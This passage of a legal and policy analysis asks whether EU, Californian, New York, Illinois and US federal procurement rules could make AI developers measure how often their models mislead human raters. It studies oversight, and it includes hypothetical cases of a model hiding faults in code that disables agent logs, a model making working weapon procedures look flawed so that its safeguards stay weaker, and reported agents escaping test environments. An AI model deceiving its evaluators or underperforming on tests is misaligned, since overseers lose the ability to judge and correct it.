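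Measure 3.5 gives researchers more freedom after release. Signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, those models' written reasoning where available, and the versions with the fewest safeguards. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow their disclosure rules. They also can't normally delay publication of findings for more than 30 business days after learning of them.

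With this access, a university team could recruit raters, obtain gold labels and publish a false approval rate without the company's permission. But it would have to persuade the company that the study concerned systemic risk. It would also usually lack a version of the model from before RLHF, which is the most important comparison. Developers often train versions with few safeguards on human ratings too, and leave out only the training that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests.

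### Whether the AI Office could ask for the rate now

Article 91 allows the European Commission to request the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require, or "any additional information that is necessary" to assess whether a developer complies. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline and the possible fines. The developer must supply the information.

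The AI Office could therefore ask a developer today whether it has ever compared raters' verdicts with gold labels, and what it found. The Office would need to explain how the answer bears on compliance. The safest request would be about the people who judge tests of systemic risk, since Article 55 plainly covers the quality of those tests. A developer could more easily resist a request about everyday chatbot answers.

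If the company has evaluators' verdicts and gold labels but has never compared them, the AI Office could probably ask it to do the calculation. Article 91 covers information as well as existing documents, so it is broader than the document subpoenas that American states have used. If the company has no gold labels, it can truthfully answer that it doesn't know how often its models mislead evaluators. Article 91 doesn't mention running a new experiment, and a developer would have good grounds to argue that a power to request information doesn't include requiring one.

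According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, a company that ignores a request or gives a misleading answer can be fined under Article 101 up to €15 million or 3% of its global annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, that is up to $600 million, three times the amount needed to deter false reporting in the earlier example. But the fine does not apply to a company that has no figure for how often its models mislead evaluators and says so.

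Other people may also tell the AI Office about an unpublished rate. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes an anonymous channel for people with professional ties to a developer, including contractors. A rater who knew about an internal audit could use it. Businesses that build products on a model can complain that its developer has broken Articles 53 to 55. Ordinary users have a separate complaints tool, but it doesn't cover these articles, so a person misled by a chatbot can't use it to challenge how the developer tested the underlying model.

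### Producing a rate that does not exist

The Commission could also measure the rate itself. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model when the information it has received is insufficient, or when it wants to investigate a systemic risk. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that the Commission can appoint independent experts, and that developers must give them access or face fines.

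The detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which dates from July. The Commission can demand access to a model's weights, its source code and the computers that run it, at any level of access that the company's own employees have. It can also require the company to switch off any logging that would record the tests, which would help keep the test questions secret. Private auditors find this difficult.

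When choosing an expert, the Commission must consider whether the expert has shared ownership, staff or resources with a developer, and any contracts with developers over at least the previous 12 months. Developers may object to an expert but don't choose one. These rules come close to ensuring the independence needed for an audit of how often models mislead evaluators. The Commission could also supply the raters.

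The Commission would find it harder to compare the model with its pre-RLHF version. It can access all elements of "the general-purpose AI model concerned" that it needs for its evaluation, but a developer could argue that the earlier version is a different model, never put on the market, and that the Act exempts research and development before release. The Commission could answer that Article 55 also covers risks arising from a model's development. If the developer's argument succeeded, the Commission could measure only the current model's rate.

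The smaller audit described earlier needs only about $170,000 of gold labels, so money would not be the main obstacle. Skilled staff may be scarcer. The chairs who oversaw the safety chapter wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people and warned that its staff already faced constant urgent deadlines. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building secure environments for testing advanced models itself, so it is at least preparing for this kind of work.

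Ordering the developer to run the audit would take longer. Article 93 allows the Commission to require measures that bring a company into compliance or reduce a systemic risk, and in serious cases to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the Commission concluded that a developer's risk assessment rested on unreliable human judgments, it could demand a better assessment, and the developer might have to measure its reviewers' errors to provide one. But the developer could offer a different remedy, such as replacing human reviewers with automated tests, and the Commission would have to explain why that wasn't enough.

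A voluntary commitment might be quicker. The Commission can make a company's promises legally binding under Article 93, and it can reopen a case if the company breaks them. A developer that wanted to end an investigation could promise to measure its false approval rate for every new model. The promise would bind only that developer, like a settlement with an American state.

None of these routes guarantees publication. Article 78 protects confidential information that companies give to the authorities, and the July regulation bars the Commission from disclosing business secrets it obtains in formal proceedings. A single percentage reveals little about how a company trains its models, so the Commission could argue that a rate it had measured itself was not a business secret. But it would have no clear duty to publish the rate, and the developer would probably object.

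### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, less than a month after its powers took effect. Some concerned safety, security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of released models. Others went to companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports more than 30 recipients in total, although Mondaq gives that figure for the training-data requests alone. The Commission didn't name the companies.

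Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, described the safety requests to journalists in Lisbon in November. The AI Office had asked the largest companies how they used outside experts to test their models and how they monitored the models after release, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Both subjects are closely related to an evaluator-deception audit, but nothing she said suggests that the AI Office asked about models misleading raters.

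Virkkunen also revealed that the Commission had sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic on 6 November about incidents in which their agents had escaped from test environments, asking how many there had been and which had occurred in Europe. The companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but the Commission had learned of some from the press. Virkkunen added that the companies themselves did not always know what their agents were doing. A duty to report works poorly when companies lack the information to report, as they do when they have not measured their false approval rate.

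KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages des agents* reports that the Commission received replies from OpenAI and Anthropic on 24 November. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, citing unnamed sources, reports that by early December the Commission was planning formal proceedings against both companies, possibly that month and otherwise in January. A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the answers.

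The cases could help settle how far the Act applies to work done before a model's release. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers already disagree about this. The escapes happened during testing, and the Act has exemptions for research, but Bloomberg's sources say the Commission could treat the escapes as a failure to assess risk. If that view prevails, a developer would find it harder to refuse access to a pre-RLHF version of a model by arguing that it was only research.

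Formal proceedings would also give the Commission a chance to examine how each company checks its human reviewers, but it may not want to. The suspected breaches concern hacking, which is plainly a systemic risk, and President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms. Officials choosing which arguments to defend in court would probably leave a new legal theory about misled raters for later.

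## California's frontier-model law and the laws of New York and Illinois

The American rules that most resemble the EU's are state laws. The first, California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), took effect on 1 January 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom called it a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York and Illinois have since passed laws that repeat much of its text. All three laws are about catastrophes and, like the EU's rules, do not mention how often human evaluators approve wrong answers.

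### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun to train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. This threshold is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The heaviest duties apply to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

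| Duty | Who has it | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk | Large developers | Public |
| Publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model | All frontier developers, with more detail from large ones | Public |
| Summarise assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months | Large developers | Office of Emergency Services |
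| Report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it | All frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers | Not applicable |

A framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, reviews its safeguards before release, uses outside assessors, and manages the risk that a model will get around oversight inside the company. SB 53 lets the company choose its approach to each subject but requires it to follow what it has written. The example developer would break the law if it promised to compare its safety reviewers' verdicts with gold labels and then didn't. If it promised only "expert human review", it could comply without learning how often the experts were wrong.

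This gives a company's lawyers a reason to keep the framework vague. But a company that has made a specific promise can't drop it quietly, because it must publish any material change to the framework, with a justification, within 30 days.

The transparency report, which developers can include in a system card, adds little. Every frontier developer must state facts such as a model's release date, languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarise the catastrophic-risk assessments they carried out under their frameworks, the results and the involvement of outside evaluators. The report therefore covers only the assessments that the framework includes, and its summary of the results can omit how reliable the human judges were.

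The ban on misleading statements might do more. Suppose the example developer writes in its system card that its "expert reviewers reliably detect" dangerous behaviour, although an internal audit found that they approve 45% of the bad cases. That would probably be a materially misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. The law excuses a statement only if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. A company that had never tested its reviewers could argue that it acted in good faith, but it might struggle to show that the claim was reasonable. It could avoid this risk by testing them or, more easily, by deleting the word "reliably". The ban doesn't cover claims about everyday accuracy, such as the quality of medical advice, though California's general consumer laws still apply to them.

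A company may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full version for five years. A company would struggle to justify redacting a false approval rate as a trade secret. But the example developer could leave the rate out of its summary without redacting anything, and readers would have no sign that it was missing.

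### Whether misleading a rater is a safety incident

SB 53 comes closest to covering misled raters in its definition of a critical safety incident. Three of the four kinds of incident involve actual harm, such as a death after a model escapes control. The fourth, which doesn't require actual harm, covers a model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert the company's controls or monitoring. The deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to elicit it and demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

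SB 53 does not define "deceptive techniques". The EU code's definition of deception doesn't require intent, but the words "uses" and "to subvert" in SB 53 suggest that the deception has to serve an end. A model that picked up a confident style because raters liked it isn't obviously using that style to subvert anything. A state lawyer could answer that training favoured the style because it led raters to miss errors, and that SB 53 requires courts to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes. But the company's reading, that the deception must serve an end, is more natural. An evaluator-deception audit couldn't settle the question, because it doesn't show intent.

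The deception must also be "against the frontier developer", so misleading an ordinary user with a wrong answer doesn't count. Misleading a rater on the company's staff plausibly does, because the rater acts for the company. Many raters are contractors who work through agencies such as Mercor, and the statute doesn't mention them. But a company that trained its model on contractors' ratings could hardly claim that the model had misled only the contractors.

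Whether a rater is part of the company's "controls or monitoring" depends on what the rating is for. Monitoring ordinarily means watching a model at work, as when an engineer reviews an agent's actions. A control restrains the model, for example by requiring a reviewer to approve its code before the code runs. A rater who compares two chatbot answers does neither in the usual sense. A court could accept the argument that the rater still qualifies because the comparisons are used in training and shape how the model later behaves, but that reading stretches the words.

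The exception for tests is meant for cases where a company tells a model to evade its monitors and the model succeeds. An evaluator-deception audit records how people judge ordinary answers and doesn't prompt the model to mislead anyone, so the exception probably doesn't apply. But a company could argue that the findings are exempt because it designed the audit to reveal misleading answers. That argument wouldn't cover earlier cases where the model misled raters during training.

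The last condition rules out most false approvals. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also contribute in one of three ways:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
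- evading the control of its developer or user

Bad medical advice that harms 1,000 people in separate conversations isn't a single incident, and it fits none of the three descriptions.

### Three cases

| Condition | The example developer's chatbot | Faulty code that passes review | Misled staff in a weapons test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive technique | Doubtful | Yes, if the model hid the fault on purpose | Yes, if the model misled them on purpose |
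| Against the developer | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Subverts controls or monitoring | Doubtful | Yes, if the code needs a reviewer's approval | Probably |
| Outside a test designed to elicit it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Materially increased catastrophic risk | No | Depends on the fault | Probably |
| Must the company report it? | No | Sometimes | Probably, once it finds out |

The example developer's raters approve 45% of wrong answers to everyday questions. Nothing about this suggests a catastrophe, so the company has no incident to report, regardless of how a court interprets the other conditions.

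In the second case, a developer's engineers use a model to write the company's own software, and reviewers approve faulty code, as raters did in the experiment by Wen and colleagues. If the fault only makes an internal website crash, the company has nothing to report. But the code might instead switch off the logs of what the company's AI agents do, and those agents might have access to the model's weights. If the model's written reasoning also shows that it chose a layout reviewers would find hard to follow, then it has deceived the developer, defeated its monitoring and made an escape more likely, so the company would probably have to report the incident. Without the written reasoning, the company could reasonably argue that it had found an ordinary bug.

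In the third case, a model writes 100 laboratory procedures for making a dangerous chemical, and the company's staff judge how many would work. The correct number is 30. The company's framework calls for stronger safeguards at 20 or more, but the model makes 12 of the working procedures look flawed, so the staff count only 18 and the company releases the model with weaker safeguards. The exception for tests doesn't apply, because the company designed this test to reveal knowledge of weapons, not deception. If the model misled the staff on purpose, the company would probably have to report the deception. If the model just explained the procedures badly, the state would find it hard to prove that it used a deceptive technique.

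A false approval rate wouldn't measure this failure, because the staff rejected correct outputs. An auditor would have to use the same verdicts and gold labels to calculate the share of correct outputs that people reject. If staff falsely approved a procedure that would fail, the company would have nothing to report.

SB 53 wouldn't require the company to take a measurement in any of these cases. The 15 days start when the company discovers an incident. A large developer's framework must describe how the company identifies incidents, but the company can choose a method that doesn't involve checking its reviewers. In the third case, a company that never compares its staff's verdicts with gold labels may never learn about the 12 procedures, and then it would have no incident to report.

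### What employees can reveal, and what a violation costs

Someone at the company may know a rate that it has kept private. SB 53 protects "covered employees", whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can tell the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a violation of the law, or about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The company may not retaliate against them or use a contract to silence them.

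If an employee shows that a disclosure contributed to their dismissal, for example, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. A large developer must also run an anonymous internal channel for disclosures, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the disclosures with its officers and directors every quarter.

This protection would cover an engineer who works on weapons tests, but probably not a contractor who rates chatbot answers through an agency, because the law covers only employees with particular duties. A covered employee who revealed the example developer's 45% rate would still need reasonable cause to believe that it pointed to a violation or a catastrophe. The best basis for that belief would be a misleading claim in the system card. California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place, protects other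 employees who report legal violations.

A violation can cost a large developer up to $1 million, depending on severity, and only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in about 26 minutes. In the earlier example, a fine had to exceed $200 million to deter false reporting. The attorney general could allege several violations, but would need 200 at the maximum penalty to reach that sum. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but SB 53 sets no civil penalty if they don't.

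Outsiders can see little of how developers are complying. Incident reports, summaries of internal-use assessments and employees' disclosures are all exempt from California's public records law. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and the governor an annual report on incidents, which can include only anonymised and aggregated information.

California's November suit against OpenAI challenges the company's statements about safety, a subject SB 53 also regulates. But the state seeks $2,500 per violation, the amount in its general laws on unfair competition and false advertising. A court could decide claims under those laws without ruling on what counts as a deceptive technique.

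### New York's power to add disclosures

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | State filings from 1 January 2027, framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that it happened | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that it happened |
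| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Own whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) originally resembled SB 53 less than it does now. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, she objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had already agreed on changes with the legislature, and she signed them in March 2026. One change defined large developers by revenue instead of computing power, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

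New York's amending bill (New York State Senate, 2026) and the Illinois law both repeat California's clause on deceptive techniques word for word, so the three cases would probably have the same outcome in all three states. Under the shorter deadline in New York and Illinois, a company can't wait until it has finished investigating, but it still needs facts that would support a reasonable belief. New York also requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject, which could make it harder to write only "expert human review".

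The more important difference is who can add to the rules. In New York, a new office in the Department of Financial Services will run the law, and it may consider additional reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. It could require large developers to disclose whether they check how accurately people judge their catastrophic-risk tests and to publish any error rates they have.

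That would require companies to publish results they already have, so a company with no figure could comply by saying so. An order to run a new audit would go beyond "reporting or publication", and a rule about everyday chatbot answers would depart from the law's focus on catastrophe. A developer would have good grounds to challenge either in court.

### What the Illinois auditor checks

A California State Assembly analysis describes an earlier version of SB 53 that would have required annual third-party audits, starting only in 2030 to give the new industry of AI auditors time to grow. The final law dropped this requirement. Illinois has adopted an audit requirement that starts before 2030. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) call it a significant step beyond the California and New York laws in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort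 to Regulate Frontier AI* describes it as the first of its kind in the United States.

Under Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), the auditor examines whether a large developer has complied with section 10, which requires it to publish a framework, follow it, issue transparency reports and avoid misleading statements. The auditor therefore compares the company's conduct largely with its own promises.

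Suppose two companies rely on staff to judge the results of weapons tests. The first company promises in its framework that "qualified experts will review all results". An auditor can check the experts' qualifications and confirm that they reviewed everything. The second company promises to measure how often its experts misjudge results. If it has no figure, the auditor should report a material deviation, and the attorney general can seek a penalty. The first company may therefore receive a better audit report even if its experts misjudge results more often.

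The audit report must include a detailed assessment of the company's internal controls, and the auditor must follow generally accepted standards and best practices. If auditors came to regard checking human judges as good practice, an auditor could criticise a company that failed to do so, but could not order the measurement.

The Illinois law handles secrecy well. The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the company has published, but the company may require the auditor to work on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

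The rules on independence are weaker. Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. But the company chooses and pays the auditor, so Brundage and colleagues' concern about repeat business still applies.

### California's rules for auditors

California began to regulate AI auditors with two laws that Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, but it did not require frontier developers to hire auditors. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* quotes Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote one of the laws, as saying that the state could not expect the industry to "simply grade its own homework".

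Her law, AB 1405, requires auditors to register with the state from 2029 and keep their reports for at least ten years. Auditors may not evaluate their own earlier work, or assign anyone who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit at the audited company in the previous 12 months. The other law, SB 813, lets the state credential "independent verification organizations" to assess AI systems, under a framework that a California State Senate press release calls voluntary. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* notes that developers can do business in California without an audit, although under one of the laws an audit can help reduce their liability.

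AB 1405 may not apply to an evaluator-deception audit. It covers audits of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. SB 53 doesn't require developers to measure a false approval rate, so an auditor could probably measure one without registering. But if a developer promised the measurement in its SB 53 framework, an audit of whether it had kept that promise would concern compliance with state law, and the independence rules would apply.

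Newsom issued an executive order on 18 September that brought some of these deadlines forward by about a year. The order also convened experts to recommend stronger AI safety laws and raised the possibility of placing verification organisations inside frontier companies, like the embedded evaluators Amodei proposed.

California requires audits in other areas. SB 1119, which Newsom signed on 10 September, requires independent child-safety audits of companion chatbots, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. The legislature could also require audits of how often models mislead evaluators, if it could defend the law in court.

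### Compelled speech

Developers would probably challenge such a law under the First Amendment, as xAI has done in its pending suit over California's law on training-data summaries. The outcome would depend heavily on which test the court applies.

The test most favourable to a state comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that a state may require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about its services, if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome. In *CTIA v. City of Berkeley* (2019), the federal appeals court that covers California used the same test to uphold a notice about radiation from mobile phones.

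Other disclosure rules have failed in court. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled against a California law that made clinics opposed to abortion post notices about state services that included abortion, a controversial subject. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the appeals court found that California probably could not make social media companies report how they defined and policed categories such as hate speech. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), it blocked a requirement that online businesses assess the risk of children seeing harmful content on their services.

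A false approval rate is more like the radiation notice than a company's opinion about hate speech, because it is a count of verdicts under stated conditions. A developer would reply that the count depends on disputed choices, such as which questions to ask and which answers are wrong. A state could strengthen its case by limiting the audit to questions with checkable answers and publishing the method with the rate.

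The state should also keep the word "deception" out of the required statement. In *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC* (2015), another federal appeals court rejected a rule that made companies say some of their products had not been found to be "conflict free", a label for minerals that don't finance armed groups in central Africa. The court thought the label implied moral responsibility for war. A company required to say its AI "deceives evaluators" could likewise object that the word implies intent.

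A duty to test is easier to defend than a duty to publish, because running an experiment isn't a statement to the public. A confidential report to a regulator does compel speech, but companies already file many such reports. The state itself could then publish the auditor's figure, as in the specimen clause.

### Federal preemption

Congress can override state law, as can federal agencies through regulations Congress has authorised, but a president can't do so by executive order alone. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. He also told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules.

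The Trump administration's position became less clear in 2026. On 2 June, Trump signed another order that gave several federal agencies a more active role in dealing with the risks of advanced AI. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) wrote in July that the Illinois law was broader and more burdensome than the administration appeared to want, but that a federal challenge was far from certain. In late September, Trump endorsed self-regulation through the voluntary White House accord. The next day, Newsom criticised him for the lack of comprehensive federal rules and did not rule out recalling California's legislature for a special session on AI (CBS News, *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks*).

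The task force could also argue that a state law burdens commerce between states too heavily. That argument has been harder to win since *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's standards for pork from other states.

All three state laws allow a federal standard to replace some or all of their requirements. California and New York can accept compliance with an equivalent federal incident-reporting standard in place of their own. Illinois can accept a federal standard in place of its whole Act, but only if the standard requires equivalent independent audits. The White House accord isn't binding, so it probably wouldn't qualify.

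A federal law could limit the states much more. If Congress set a disclosure standard and barred states from adding to it, that bar could invalidate a state duty to publish false-approval rates, even if the federal standard didn't mention human evaluators. A narrower bar, covering only state rules about catastrophic risk, might still allow a consumer-protection law about convincing wrong answers, which are closer to what the audit measures. Even without a new federal law, SB 53 doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a developer and a federal body.

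## Conditions set by government and corporate buyers

A buyer can demand a model's false approval rate as a term of sale, without new legislation. A government agency that wants to know how often its staff would accept a chatbot's wrong answers can write the test into its contract. A developer that dislikes the term can decline the sale, and one that accepts it has a weaker complaint about compelled speech. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court stopped the US government from using funding conditions to control what recipients say outside the funded programme, but a test of the product an agency is buying is much easier to defend.

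Buyers and sellers sometimes end their relationship over contract terms. In early 2026, Anthropic and the Defense Department clashed over the conditions under which the military could use Claude. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) calls this the government's "very public breakup" with the company.

### What M-26-04 requires

In July 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only large language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. On 11 December 2025, Russell Vought, director of the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), signed memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, which told agencies how to apply them. Under the memorandum, truth-seeking means that a model must answer truthfully when users want facts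 or analysis, put accuracy and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory (Vought, 2025).

The memorandum binds agencies, which must bind vendors by contract. Agencies must ask every vendor of a language model for some documents, and may ask for more depending on the planned use.

| What the agency requests | Must it ask? | What the example developer could supply |
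|---|---|---|
| Acceptable use policy, user guides and a contact for feedback | Yes | Documents with nothing about raters |
| Model, system or data card | Yes | A card reporting 82% accuracy |
| Post-training activities that affect factual accuracy | No | A description of its RLHF |
| Scores for honesty or accuracy on ambiguous and straightforward questions | No | Whatever scores it already has |

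The documentation requirement is less demanding than it looks, because Vought says that cards "often" include a summary of training, known risks and benchmark scores but does not list these as required.

Where practicable, agencies should also avoid making a vendor disclose sensitive technical data such as model weights. That limit would hardly cover a false approval rate, which reveals little about how a model works. National security systems are exempt, although Vought encourages agencies to apply the principles to them where they can. Agencies also don't have to apply the requirements to models they obtain under a free, open-source licence.

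The memorandum expires on 11 December 2027 unless OMB decides otherwise. Terms already in contracts would normally stay in force, but agencies would no longer have to include them in new ones.

### Whether truth-seeking covers misled evaluators

An agency has a reasonable argument for asking how often a model misleads human evaluators. RLHF is a post-training activity, and it can affect factual accuracy if raters reward convincing errors. A model that sounds certain when it is wrong also fails to acknowledge uncertainty, which may be why people approve its errors. Vought introduces his list of further evidence with "such as", so an agency can ask for evidence that is not on it.

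The vendor would answer that the false approval rate falls outside the principle, because it concerns what people believe rather than what a model says. On that reading, training improved the example developer's model, because its accuracy rose. The agency could reply that its staff rely on checking the answers and would now miss more errors. The agency probably has the stronger argument, because any extra request only has to be directly relevant to the principles.

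Getting the vendor to measure the rate is harder. Vought's memorandum only lets agencies request the results of bias evaluations that a vendor has already conducted, although Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts* describes it as telling vendors to "measure and disclose political bias". The same limit applies to honesty and accuracy scores, so the example developer could truthfully reply that it had no false approval rate to report.

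The agency could then refuse to buy, because it must obtain enough information to judge whether the model complies. It could also score competing bids partly on the rate, since the memorandum expressly permits agencies to use vendors' disclosures this way. A developer with no rate to report could still bid but would lose points. The memorandum does not prevent an agency from making the test a condition of the contract, but does not require it to do so.

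### Vendors that evaluate themselves

Merve Hickok, of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, criticises this reliance on vendors' evidence in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (2026). She argues that companies can tune their models to do well on popular benchmarks, and that the government should not leave testing to those who profit from the result. She writes that an earlier OMB memorandum required independent evaluation of AI systems, but that M-26-04 does not mention such evaluation for language models. Users' complaints about false answers also go mostly to the vendor, which decides what to do about them.

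Her example of a thin disclosure is xAI's model card for Grok 4, which acknowledged deception and sycophancy but gave no meaningful detail on what the company had done about them. An agency that accepted such a card would know that the problem existed but not how large it was.

Hickok calls the treatment of existing contracts a "massive loophole". Agencies need to add the new terms to these contracts only "to the extent practicable", although they should do so before using any option to extend one. Most leading developers already had federal contracts when OMB issued the memorandum. xAI's 18-month deal dates from September 2025, so it could continue into 2027 without the new terms.

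Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told a Senate subcommittee that the repercussions for selling the government an inaccurate model "are pretty harsh". Vought directs agencies to make the requirements material to payment, so that they can end a contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. Hickok responds that, as of March 2026, the administration had imposed no such repercussions and had expanded its use of Grok despite complaints from her organisation and others about its false and inflammatory answers.

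EPIC, a privacy organisation, and its coalition partners warned that because the principles are undefined, an administration could use them to press developers to change their models for political reasons. Measuring a false approval rate with a fixed method leaves less room for such pressure than testing for "ideological" content. But an agency could still decide which answers counted as wrong if it chose politically disputed questions, so it should use questions with checkable answers.

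### The standard clause from the General Services Administration

The clearest application of M-26-04 so far is a standard clause for language models from the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies use. GSA issued the clause on 28 September 2026, after two drafts, and it took effect on 19 October. The clause applies when the government is buying a product in which a language model is a material feature and government data will pass through the model. GSA still plans a formal rulemaking.

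GSA weakened the clause's truthfulness requirement during revision. According to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026), the June draft would have required contractors to ensure that a model was truthful. The final version requires "reasonable efforts" to make it prioritise accuracy and objectivity. An agency could argue that a developer which trains on human ratings without checking them has not made reasonable efforts, but the developer could cite its accuracy scores in response.

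Several other terms come close to the measurement.

| Term of the clause | Why it may not produce a false approval rate |
|---|---|
| The government may run automated assessments of truthfulness and other factors | An automated assessment includes no human verdicts |
| The contractor must supply documents and testing methods tied to the principles on request | The contractor may never have tested this |
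| The contractor must give notice within seven days of a change that materially degrades performance or truthfulness | Accuracy may rise while errors become harder to catch |
| The contractor must give notice within 72 hours of actual knowledge of a material violation | A contractor that does not measure may never acquire the knowledge |

The right to run assessments, quoted in FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, partly addresses Hickok's complaint about self-evaluation, because the government no longer has to trust the vendor's scores. The government can also choose the questions without showing them to the vendor. If GSA saved the model's answers, its staff could judge them afterwards and experts could supply gold labels, although a vendor might object that human review goes beyond an "automated" assessment. GSA would still lack a version of the model from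 before RLHF.

Like California's incident-reporting rule, the 72-hour rule described in MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* gives a contractor a small reason not to look for problems. However, a high false approval rate would not necessarily violate the GSA clause.

*‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) reports that GSA cut the list of "unbiased AI principles" but still requires contractors to supply documents and testing methods tied to them. A GSA spokesperson told Will that the agency had worked closely with commenters to clarify contractors' duties and make the clause more commercially workable. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the final clause was better balanced, but that officials could still interpret the duty of accuracy broadly to push a political agenda.

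### Other public buyers, companies and insurers

Public buyers elsewhere have similar powers but have focused on disclosure. California requires bidders to disclose any generative AI in what they sell to the state and to complete a fact sheet about it. UK procurement guidance encourages departments to ask bidders about AI, and central departments publish records of many of the algorithmic tools they use.

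The EU offers public buyers model contract clauses, which it updated in March 2025. The version for high-risk systems already covers accuracy, human oversight and audits, so a buyer could add a false approval rate to those terms. But the clauses are voluntary, and neither they nor the Californian and British rules specifically call for the rate.

A bank or hospital could also negotiate a contract that requires testing how often a model misleads human evaluators. Such contracts are usually private, so outsiders can't tell how many buyers have tried.

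Insurers have a more direct interest in test results. Armilla, a start-up that began selling cover for AI errors through Lloyd's of London in 2025, assesses a model before insuring it. It gave the example of a policy that might pay out if the share of a chatbot's answers that were right fell from 95% to 85%. Such a policy requires a baseline and a later measurement, as an evaluator-deception audit does, but it tracks accuracy. An insurer might also ask for the false approval rate if a customer relied on employees to catch errors before they caused losses.

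### A specimen contract term

The following illustrative term is for a federal agency that wants to use the example developer's model to help staff answer questions about public benefits.

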